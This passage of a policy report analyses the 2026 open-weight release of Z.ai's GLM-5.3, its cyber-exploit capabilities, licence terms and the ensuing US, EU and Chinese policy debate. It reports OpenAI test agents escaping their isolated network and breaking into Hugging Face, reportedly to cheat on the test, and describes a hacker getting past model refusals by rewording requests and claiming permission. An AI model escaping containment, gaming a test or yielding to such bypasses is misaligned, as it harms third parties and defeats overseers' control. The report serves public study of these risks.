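Before the announcement, Z.ai had help from researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six Chinese security teams, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). Together they used the model to test real software, and it found more than 2,400 flaws. This was good evidence of the model's ability to find flaws, but it did not establish whether the safeguards would hold against someone trying to misuse it.

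Z.ai was supposed to answer that question in the two weeks that followed. Z.ai's Li Zixuan said the company had added them specifically for a comprehensive security evaluation, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). But the model card gives no results from this evaluation and describes no changes made because of it. Its cyber scores are the ones Z.ai had announced on 14 August. So Z.ai either left the model's cyber ability alone and worked on its refusals, or did not measure that ability again.

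Fasano and colleagues later got past the safeguards, which shows that the safeguards were still not strong after two weeks. It doesn't show whether the safeguards had improved, because nobody has published a success rate against the 14 August version.

It is also hard to tell who decided to release Z.ai's model. Its card names neither a reviewer nor a limit that would have stopped the release, whereas OpenAI named the body that reviewed gpt-oss and the level the model had to stay below. Z.ai had written a suitable risk management framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, but the card does not mention it. Z.ai also set the approximate release date before the evaluation was complete, which suggests that it did not expect the results to prevent publication.

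Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were managing open-weight risks in a more sophisticated way. Wagner is well placed to know, but he is not a detached observer, because his organisation has done joint work with Z.ai. Publicly citing safety as the reason sets a precedent, since people can now ask the next developer with a similar model why it did not wait.

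#### Would OpenAI's question have stopped it?

OpenAI had asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Z.ai's own figures allow a similar comparison in cyber between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, only 4.5 points above Kimi K3. The difference was much larger in exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench against Kimi K3's 32.2, and completed 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours against Kimi K3's 36.

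By this standard, GLM-5.3 significantly advanced the open frontier in exploit-writing. Publishing its weights might still be justified, because the benefits to defenders also count, but not by OpenAI's reasoning for gpt-oss. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai stressed a limit on the danger, saying the model was better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

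#### Trusted access after the weights are out

Z.ai also promised to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. A developer can enforce such a limit only on a service it runs. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

Hugging Face lets developers require people to request access before downloading a model, but GLM-5.3's repository record shows that Z.ai left this setting off. The setting would not have kept out a determined attacker, since anyone approved could pass on a copy, but it might have slowed casual misuse and given Z.ai some record of who had the model.

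Z.ai publicly released GLM-5.3 on 28 August. IT Home reported that Z.ai announced the release that evening, and KIberblick's German report, *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), gives the same date. The Italian technology firm noze dates the release to the 25th, probably because Z.ai created the repository that day. According to noze, the repository had more than 94,000 downloads by 2 September, and other developers had already made compressed versions that need less hardware.

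### What the licence restricts

GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which the repository record lists as "glm-5.3" in the category for non-standard licences. GLM-5.2 had come out under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use, as did GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released at around the same time as GLM-5.3. Flash has 320 billion parameters, a figure sometimes wrongly given for GLM-5.3.

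According to noze's reading of the text, the licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word, with one added condition. The condition applies to companies that sell others access to run or fine-tune the model, if they and their affiliates took in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. They must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Products that merely contain the model are exempt, as are services that pass requests on to a model hosted elsewhere.

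The review requirement applies to a group unlikely to carry out cyberattacks. An attacker running the model on a rented server doesn't have to pass a review and would hardly be deterred by a licence. A review could still help if it led large cloud companies to monitor their customers for misuse, but a small hosting company with no monitoring falls below the threshold for review.

The condition is also commercially useful to Z.ai, which now has a say in whether the biggest cloud companies may offer GLM-5.3. Those companies could offer it at a lower price than Z.ai does. The wording fits either a commercial or a security purpose, and Z.ai has described it as a matter of security.

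### Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month before Z.ai's announcement, and planned to publish the weights within 11 days. On the model's download page, *Kimi K3*, the company presents the release as a way to make frontier intelligence openly available for research and deployment. It justifies the release there by its benefits, without claiming that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

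In an early test, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, according to TechInformed. Moonshot AI then released the model's weights under a custom licence.

Even so, the case for withholding Kimi K3 was weaker than the case for withholding GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3 had not completed any exploits on ExploitBench. Fewer attackers can also run Kimi K3 on their own machines, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3.

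### Safety reasons and commercial ones

Developers have commercial reasons both to publish weights and to withhold them, but they seldom state those reasons. Z.ai's two-week delay cost it little. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month and pay-as-you-go access, both available before the weights came out. Until then, customers had to get the model from Z.ai. Moonshot AI waited 11 days to release Kimi K3's weights, so Z.ai's delay was not exceptionally long, but the reason it gave was unusual.

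Warning that a model is good at hacking also advertises it. KrASIA describes cybersecurity as a new selling point for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen point out that another Chinese company, the security firm 360, had claimed in June that its own system matched Mythos. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, alongside the delay, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The announcement did not immediately lift Z.ai's shares, which fell 3.6 per cent that day.

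Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed providers should not control them. It backed this with an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to the model. Both the programme and the argument for openness serve Z.ai's business as well as the public, but this does not make the safety reason false.

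Anthropic's motives are also mixed. Restricting Mythos Preview presumably cost it some sales, which makes its concern more believable. But it makes its money from closed models, and its warnings about GLM-5.3 also discourage customers from choosing a cheaper rival. OpenAI stood to gain from gpt-oss, which it designed to work with the same programming interface as its paid models, so that developers can easily move from the free model to a paid one.

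A developer's motives are hard to establish from outside, so what it publishes about its testing is a better guide. OpenAI described its hostile training, gave the results and listed the weaknesses of its method, so others can check whether its conclusion follows. Z.ai explained in detail how it ran its benchmarks, but not what it learned in the two weeks it gave as its reason for waiting.

| Model and date | Reason the developer gave | Main evidence | Decision | What followed |
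|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI), August 2025 | Below High in biology and cyber, and little advance on other open models in biology | Malicious fine-tuning, compared with o3 and, in biology, three open-weight models | Published the weights | Much stronger open-weight models within a year |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | Cyber: defenders need a head start | The model built complete exploits without human help | Limited access to Project Glasswing | An open-weight model came close on ExploitBench in under five months |
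| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), July 2026 | Open access to a frontier model | Test by two government institutes before the weights came out | Published the weights after about 11 days | GLM-5.3 overtook it in exploit-writing within weeks |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), August 2026 | Cyber: capability grew faster than expected | Benchmarks and a search for real flaws with Chinese partners; no published results from the two-week evaluation | Published the weights after two weeks, with a licence condition for very large hosts | Anthropic's testers got past its safeguards at least 64 per cent of the time |

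## What governments, companies and critics argued

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 during an American political dispute over Chinese open-weight models. Politicians and companies objected to these models for at least five reasons, only one of which was hacking. A policy that addresses one objection may do nothing about another.

| Objection | What could go wrong | Does keeping the weights private help? | Does it apply to American open-weight models? |
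|---|---|---|---|
| Attack capability | Criminals use the model to break into computers | Yes, if they can't get an equal model elsewhere | Yes |
| Biology | Someone uses the model to help make a biological weapon | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Hidden flaws and dependence | Businesses rely on a model that is insecure, politically slanted or later hard to replace | Only by slowing its spread | Much less |
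| Copying | A developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model | No, because the copying comes before release | Only if the developer copied |
| Competition | Free models take customers from paid ones and discourage investment | Yes | Yes |

The objections about cyberattacks and biology concern what people who download the weights could do with them. The other objections mostly concern who made the model, how they made it or what it costs, and they explain most of what American officials threatened or proposed against open-weight models in 2026.

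### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The dispute intensified after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, which means training its own model on their output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions and of additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Both men objected to copying, and their objection would have been just as strong if Moonshot AI had kept the weights closed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could account for the model's performance.

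Fearing a broad crackdown, 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published an open letter on 24 July urging Washington not to over-restrict open-weight models (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that Microsoft organised the letter and that it grew to 235 signatories. The signatories argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse those too. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

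Many signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells the processors that run open-weight models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on, and Meta has published weights of its own. OpenAI's interests are less clear because it sells closed models but has also published the weights of gpt-oss.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever wanted a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He wrote that whether a model's weights were published was irrelevant to this threat, because the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trained in secret for the Chinese army.

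His second fear was that models would be misused in cyber or biological attacks, or would pursue goals their developers did not intend. He accepted that open weights could be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who probably don't operate as legitimate American businesses. He instead asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

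Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example was that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He gave no cyber example, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview over cyber risk less than four months earlier. Software is a harder case for his view, because a maintainer can sometimes write and distribute a patch within days.

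Amodei's proposal does not specify what should happen to a model that does badly on the tests. A closed developer could add filters and vet its customers, while the developer of an open-weight model would have to change the weights or keep them private. A rule that treats both alike could therefore restrict open-weight developers much more. Such a rule would also help Anthropic commercially, as would the limits on chips and distillation. But Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models, which would have helped Anthropic more directly.

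Tech Policy Press published a similar view from outside the industry. The article called a ban a terrible idea but argued that open-weight developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. However, many of the usual ways to reduce cyber risk work only while the developer controls access.

Some of the opposition to open weights was about economics rather than misuse. Ball called them "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in better models. He also predicted that if open weights dominated, the state would end up providing AI. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that he had misunderstood how markets create value, and that a mix of open and closed models would spread defensive tools more widely. Ball's employer signed the letter defending open models soon after he made these remarks, even though it would benefit if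 investors and customers preferred closed ones.

### OpenAI's warning about GLM-5.3

On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that several companies had released open-weight models whose cyber skills were only months behind those of the best models, and that another, due at the end of August, would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name that model, but his link led to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

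Brockman's main evidence was an accident at his own company, OpenAI. Its agents were the intruder that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to fight off in July. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards when they escaped their isolated network and broke into Hugging Face's systems by combining previously unknown flaws with passwords leaked online. Uren reports that they did it to cheat on the test. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models, and he expected ordinary attackers to have similar abilities within months.

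The accident is good evidence that a model can attack a real company without human direction. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because the agents included an unreleased model more capable than any model on sale, and no one had shown that GLM-5.3 could do the same.

Brockman asked organisations to give AI agents to their security teams, scan their most exposed systems, work through their backlog of known flaws and have the agents write patches for people to review. He did not ask anyone to withhold weights. As an example, he said GPT-5.6 Sol had found 13 problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. Many of the problems were probably not exploitable on their own, and a simple website with one owner is far easier to repair than a hospital's network.

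He recommended OpenAI's products throughout but noted that competitors also sell suitable tools. OpenAI gains customers if companies believe him, though the advice is reasonable regardless of who gives it.

In October, OpenAI proposed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments fund better defences and require developers, hosting services, businesses and users to secure the systems they control before advanced offensive capabilities became widely available. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for almost eight weeks. If a model that can build complete browser exploits counts as advanced, anyone who could rent the hardware already had access to some of that capability.

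### Preparing for wide access

Others had already concluded that it was too late to control who gets these capabilities. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this as an admission that governments can no longer confine the capability to benign users. He agreed, calling any attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle". He argued that governments should plan for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and focus on securing their own systems and those of companies.

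His best evidence concerned closed models. The security firm OALABS had obtained the working files of a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker carelessly edited his CV on a server he had hacked. His instructions were often vague, and the models worked out the remaining steps, from finding possible flaws to writing exploits. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, said he had permission to test the system, and carried on.

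The case weakens the argument for withholding weights, because it shows how much an attacker with little skill could do with models that their developers supposedly controlled. But OpenAI and Anthropic could still have closed the attacker's accounts or asked for proof that he had permission, which nobody could have done if he had been running an open-weight model. Uren thought the attacker could have automated as much with the open-weight Qwen 3.6, but did not report testing this.

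Uren's headline was also premature. When he wrote, the best open-weight models were about level with Opus 4.6, which was far weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits. GLM-5.3 arrived two months later, and no desktop version of Mythos 5 had appeared by December. Even if wide access is inevitable, its timing matters to people preparing for it. A government that expects to need two years to replace insecure equipment has good reason to value an extra six months. The Five Eyes agencies could ask companies to patch without believing that restriction was useless.

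### The case against restriction

Nathan Lambert's April article in Interconnects, published the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was the first of the main replies to the case for restriction. He recalled that people had called open weights extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and again in 2023 with GPT-4, and that the alarm had passed both times. He considered cyber risk different because the weakness of existing computer systems is far more tangible than the earlier biological risk. He accepted that it might make publishing models above some capability level "morally grey".

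Lambert nevertheless opposed a general ban, because he thought a country that stopped publishing models would lose its influence over the technology to another country, and because he expected few attackers to be able to run a model like Mythos Preview. He guessed that it might have eight trillion parameters and need about a hundred H100 processors, at roughly $10,000 a day, but he warned readers not to treat these figures as established.

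The estimate was reasonable for a copy of Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with less than a tenth as many parameters as Lambert had guessed. Model size therefore protected defenders much less than he expected. He reconsidered his position in October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

Joshua Saxe (2026) made a more confident case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, written on 1 July. He argued that a new capability's effect on safety depends on who adopts it, how and how quickly. In his view, defenders outnumber attackers, own more processors and can check their software before releasing it. He thought they also have more to gain, because a skilled and well-funded team can already get into any organisation it chooses. As evidence, he noted that attackers had been able to use AI for deceptive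 messages for years without transforming their methods.

This argument overlooks the people who gain the most from a model. A skilled team may gain little from GLM-5.3, but there are many more people like the hacker in Addis Ababa, who lacked such a team's abilities. Evidence about deceptive messages is also a poor guide to automated exploit-writing, which no open-weight model did well when Saxe wrote. His claims about how quickly defenders adopt new tools have to be judged by what happened after August.

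Saxe argued for American open weights on the grounds that democracies could otherwise come to depend on Chinese models. He asked readers to imagine 80 per cent of the AI work in democracies running on models under Beijing's indirect control, with those models issuing commands on companies' servers. He granted that stronger American open-weight models would help attackers work out of sight, but thought Chinese control would be a far greater danger. He did not estimate the size of either danger, but he raised the important question of what businesses will use if nobody offers them an American alternative.

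Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, based his argument in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* on the Hugging Face break-in. He pointed out that a closed model had carried out the attack and a commercially hosted model had refused to help analyse it, while an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had helped. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without having to send passwords or attack code to another company. Ng compared a model to a hammer, whose safety depends mostly on its user, and accused closed developers of stoking fear to obtain rules that would hobble their competitors. Ng also has an interest, since his company's readers and students build products with these models.

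Uren agreed that the episode showed why defenders need open-weight models, and opposed an outright ban partly for that reason. But he also saw the break-in as a preview of what attackers might do with future open weights, because OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test and attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards themselves. In response to the refusal, Brockman advised organisations to apply for access to OpenAI's vetted defensive model before they need it. That would deal with refusals, but customers would still have to send sensitive records to OpenAI.

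The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, questioned whether restricting a model limits what people can do. Its *Model Panic* reports that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle soon got results comparable to Mythos Preview's by using older open-weight models on the same software. Aisle compared its method to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere".

The comparison is convincing for finding flaws, a skill that was already widespread, but less so for building complete exploits, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict the model. The firms also knew which programs had turned out to contain flaws, a hint that Mythos Preview did not have. Their results show that Anthropic could not limit flaw-finding to its chosen partners, but they do not show whether attackers could already build complete exploits.

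### What Washington did

The US government's strongest action over AI and hacking in 2026 was against closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the country, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). R Street attributes the order to concern about cyber risk and says the models were unavailable for 18 days.

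Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, and R Street concluded that the US government had driven customers to a Chinese competitor. Nobody has shown how many switched. GLM-5.2 was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so it did not give attackers an equal substitute. But trusted defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, so the order removed the advantage that Anthropic's vetting was supposed to give them.

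By October the administration had gone further, with a new framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered open weights. A licensing scheme for published weights could also be challenged in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any such scheme.

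#### The House chairmen's report

Congress focused mostly on Chinese models in American businesses. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China, opened an inquiry in April. The announcement, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), cited growing adoption and unauthorised copying. In July, members of both committees also took part in a war game about China obtaining AI at the level of Mythos. The exercise dealt with a hostile state rather than criminals downloading open model weights.

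The chairmen published their findings on 20 November. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The inquiry found that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb used customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take six months.

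The comparison with Huawei is only partly fair. Airbnb ran its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. A company can also keep running weights it has already downloaded, so losing its supplier would harm it less than it would harm a customer who needs spare parts. Hidden behaviour remains a danger, because a business that has all of a model's weights may still be unable to tell how the model will act in an unusual situation.

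In the foreword, the chairmen named attack capability as a further risk. They cited Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 and wrote that someone could strip a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. That overstates the evidence, since Epoch AI still measured an overall cyber lag of six to seven months in October.

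Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the inquiry recommended an American open-weight initiative, a record of the AI components inside a product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures make sense against dependence and hidden flaws, but they would not keep GLM-5.3 from a criminal, and a strong American open-weight model would give criminals another choice. To address attacks, the chairmen recommended sharing threat information and strengthening defences, as Brockman and Uren also proposed. These recommendations take up more pages than any other group.

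The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* had dismissed the inquiry in August. Its article *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies. The cost prediction is plausible, given why the companies chose these models.

#### Testing Chinese models quickly

In June, Remler (2026) made a broader case against Chinese AI in *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covering military power, cyberattacks, biology, censorship, espionage and economic dependence. He located the greatest risks in the political system that produces the models. According to one of his figures, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is a risk to businesses that use such agents,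 which outsiders might hijack. It is easily confused with the risk that the models would help someone attack other people's computers, for which the figure provides little evidence.

Remler argued that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. This usefully corrects an excessive focus on lag, because a better closed model does not make a hospital any safer from an open-weight model that can break into it. But a model's abilities alone do not show how much its release adds to existing risk.

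None of his six recommendations would stop a release. The most practical is for the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, since its earlier assessments had come weeks or months late. The department's testing body, CAISI, took 20 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.3. The difference would have mattered to a company deciding what to patch in September. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported the work, and CNAS says it keeps editorial control.

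### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act regulates open-weight models by their risk, not their country of origin. It exempts developers who publish under a free licence from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. A voluntary code of practice lists cyberattacks as one of four systemic risks. The others are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

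The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its cyber capability. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model but differ greatly in their ability to write exploits. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, which would stop law-abiding companies from offering it. Existing copies would remain, however, so the useful parts of the law are those that apply before release.

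Özcan and colleagues, writing from Brussels in 2025, thought that existing rules were not equipped for models that nobody can recall. They proposed releasing models in tiers, with access widening only after developers show that wider access is safe. A developer could start by giving access to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did, and publish the weights only at the end. This is better than a single permanent choice between open and closed, because the developer can respond to new evidence while it still controls access.

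The proposal depends on tests that remain valid after publication, when anyone can train the model further. A tier for open weights would need a large safety margin to allow for improvements like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, and that margin would keep some harmless models private.

China's government has so far encouraged publication. According to the American committees, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which the committees present as a plan to make other countries dependent. Z.ai's Li Zixuan gave a commercial explanation in November 2025, quoted by Uren, saying the company had to be open for people to use its models. Both explanations can be true, since a government may have strategic reasons to support what companies do to win customers.

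Uren, R Street and the House chairmen all mention reports from the summer that Beijing was considering changing course and limiting overseas access to its best models. Uren suspected that a government so fond of control would dislike publishing tools for hackers, and predicted that releases of capable open weights were coming to an end. His reasoning is sensible, but he is guessing at Beijing's motives, and a wish to keep valuable technology at home would explain such limits equally well. Chinese developers kept publishing weights in the meantime, including Z.ai in August and Moonshot AI in November.

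### When other countries publish anyway

The four open-weight models that raised the most concern about hacking in 2026 were GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All are Chinese, so an American law against publishing weights would not have stopped their release. Just Security published an argument that such a law would not slow China either, and would push governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford closed models towards Chinese ones. The law would therefore harm the United States, while attackers could still use the Chinese models.

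This reply is a strong argument against a ban on all American open weights, but a weaker one against a limit on the most capable models. An American model that writes exploits less well than GLM-5.3 gives attackers little they did not already have. A model as good as Mythos 5 would give them a great deal, and no foreign developer had released weights that matched it by the autumn. A limit could therefore prevent some harm if it applied only to models more capable than the best open weights already available. The limit would have to rise as foreign developers released better models, so it could only delay the danger.

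The effect of one developer's restraint depends on how many others are ready to publish. Remler counts seven leading Chinese developers. Suppose each independently has a 30 per cent chance of publishing a model with some dangerous capability within six months. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92 per cent. If one developer promises to hold back, this overall chance falls only to 88 per cent. If a shared rule instead cuts each developer's chance to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to 52 per cent. The probabilities are invented, and real decisions are not independent, because companies watch their rivals. But the example shows why one company's promise achieves so little, and why even an effective agreement may only delay publication.

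The GLM-5.3 release allows a rougher estimate from actual events. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, and on 16 October Epoch AI still ranked the model first among open-weight models in cyber. By that measure, no other developer had published the weights of an equal model for at least 49 days. Had Z.ai kept the weights private, attackers might have waited at least that much longer for a model that good. The wait might have been longer still, because other developers can study and build on published weights, or shorter if a competitor had hurried to fill the gap.

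The United States could not have ordered that delay. It can try to influence foreign developers before they publish, and Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right points. Amodei favored restricting chips and distillation. Restricting chips would make it harder to train large models, although Remler notes that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) made GLM-5 compatible with chips from China's Huawei. Limiting distillation would help only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on it, and even OpenAI's Ball doubted that it did in the case of Kimi K3. Neither measure is well suited to preventing an upgrade like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, because Z.ai already had the base model and only needed to train it further.

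Controls on hosting would apply after a model's weights were published. The government could forbid American cloud companies to run certain models, or require them to watch for abuse. Either rule would inconvenience attackers who rent computers in the United States, but a ban without exceptions would also take the models away from defenders such as Hugging Face. Criminals could still rent machines abroad or use ones they had broken into.

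An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the important developers. Saxe thought it was hopeless because the two governments had failed to cooperate on Taiwan, Iran and climate change. Amodei was more hopeful about testing, which he said would have to be global to be effective, but his reason was again biological risk, since a pandemic would threaten China too. The two countries have a weaker shared interest in preventing cyberattacks. Both run vulnerable software and suffer from cybercrime, but their intelligence services also break into foreign networks, so each government has some reason to want flaws to remain in the other's systems.

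## What happened to attackers and defenders once capable weights were public

No such agreement existed in August 2026, so when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, attackers and defenders got them on the same day. Defenders had already used other models to find thousands of flaws. In October, security firms reported far more break-ins than usual. Investigators could rarely tell which models the attackers had used, but the open-weight models they identified most clearly were DeepSeek's.

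### From a flaw to an installed fix

Before a flaw stops being dangerous, someone has to find it and report it to the program's maintainers, the maintainers have to write a fix and ship it in a new version, and users have to install that version. An attacker can exploit the flaw between any two of these steps.

| Once somebody has... | An attacker can... | A model helps defenders by... |
|---|---|---|
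| found the flaw | find it independently and use it as a zero-day | reading more code than people have time for |
| reported it | use it while the maintainers work through other reports | reproducing the flaw and weeding out false reports |
| written the fix | read the fix, if the code is public, and work back to the flaw | drafting and testing the patch |
| shipped the new version | compare it with the old one and attack users who haven't updated | checking whether the update breaks anything |
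| installed it | look for another flaw | looking for that flaw first |

By custom, whoever finds a serious flaw gives the maintainers up to 90 days to ship a fix before publishing the details. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security expert Himanshu Anand considers this custom out of date. One assumption behind it is that the finder is probably the only person who has noticed the flaw, which was reasonable when finding one took a specialist several weeks. If a researcher and a criminal run the same model on the same code, they may well find the same flaw within days of each other.

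The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. During this gap, models save attackers more work than they save defenders. Working back from a fix to an exploit used to require a scarce skill. Anthropic gave its closed model Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight complete exploits from 21 Windows kernel patches, although Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code.

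In the Windows test, Mythos Preview first crashed the system after 31 minutes and finished all eight exploits within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. A Windows update typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of an organisation's machines, and those machines usually aren't forced to restart until day 11. A better model does little to shorten that wait, because much of it is spent testing the update and finding a time when staff can do without their computers.

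Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in the program Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Speed alone doesn't prove that the attackers used a model, since skilled people have always been able to exploit some flaws within a day.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Defenders have gained most at the first step, finding vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla used it on its Firefox browser. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) describes a flaw in the handling of tables that fuzzers had missed for years. Several of the other flaws would let an attacker escape one of the browser's sandboxes, but only after breaking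 in through a separate flaw.

Z.ai keeps a public register of flaws found using its models. eWeek reports that it listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when the company announced GLM-5.3. By 18 August, four days later, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them, or about 2 per cent. A low figure is appropriate at that stage, because publishing details before a fix exists would help attackers, but it means outsiders can check only a small part of the total. Both Z.ai's figure and Anthropic's also count flaws found, which don't make software safer until they are fixed.

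The repairs make work for everyone who runs the software. Microsoft publishes a batch of fixes each month. In *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, Ullrich (2026) counted 622 vulnerabilities in the July batch and another 427 in Chromium, the code on which Microsoft's Edge browser is based, and he blamed AI for the numbers. The batch came out six weeks before GLM-5.3's weights, so that model can't have contributed, and defenders using closed models probably account for much of the rise. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, Sabin (2026) reported that by late October security staff were struggling with attacks, new vulnerabilities and false alarms at the same time.

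A successful search by defenders also gives attackers more fixes to study, and an open-weight model later made use of exactly this in Firefox.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mozilla labels Firefox's security fixes as ordinary improvements in the public source code, so they don't attract attention before the new version ships. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could recognise such fixes and exploit the flaws behind them before users received the update.

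The tests were run offline and copied the conditions an unsophisticated hacker would face. For each version of Firefox, the model received the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. After an opening instruction, it worked without help. Its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker who could do that could also steal saved passwords.

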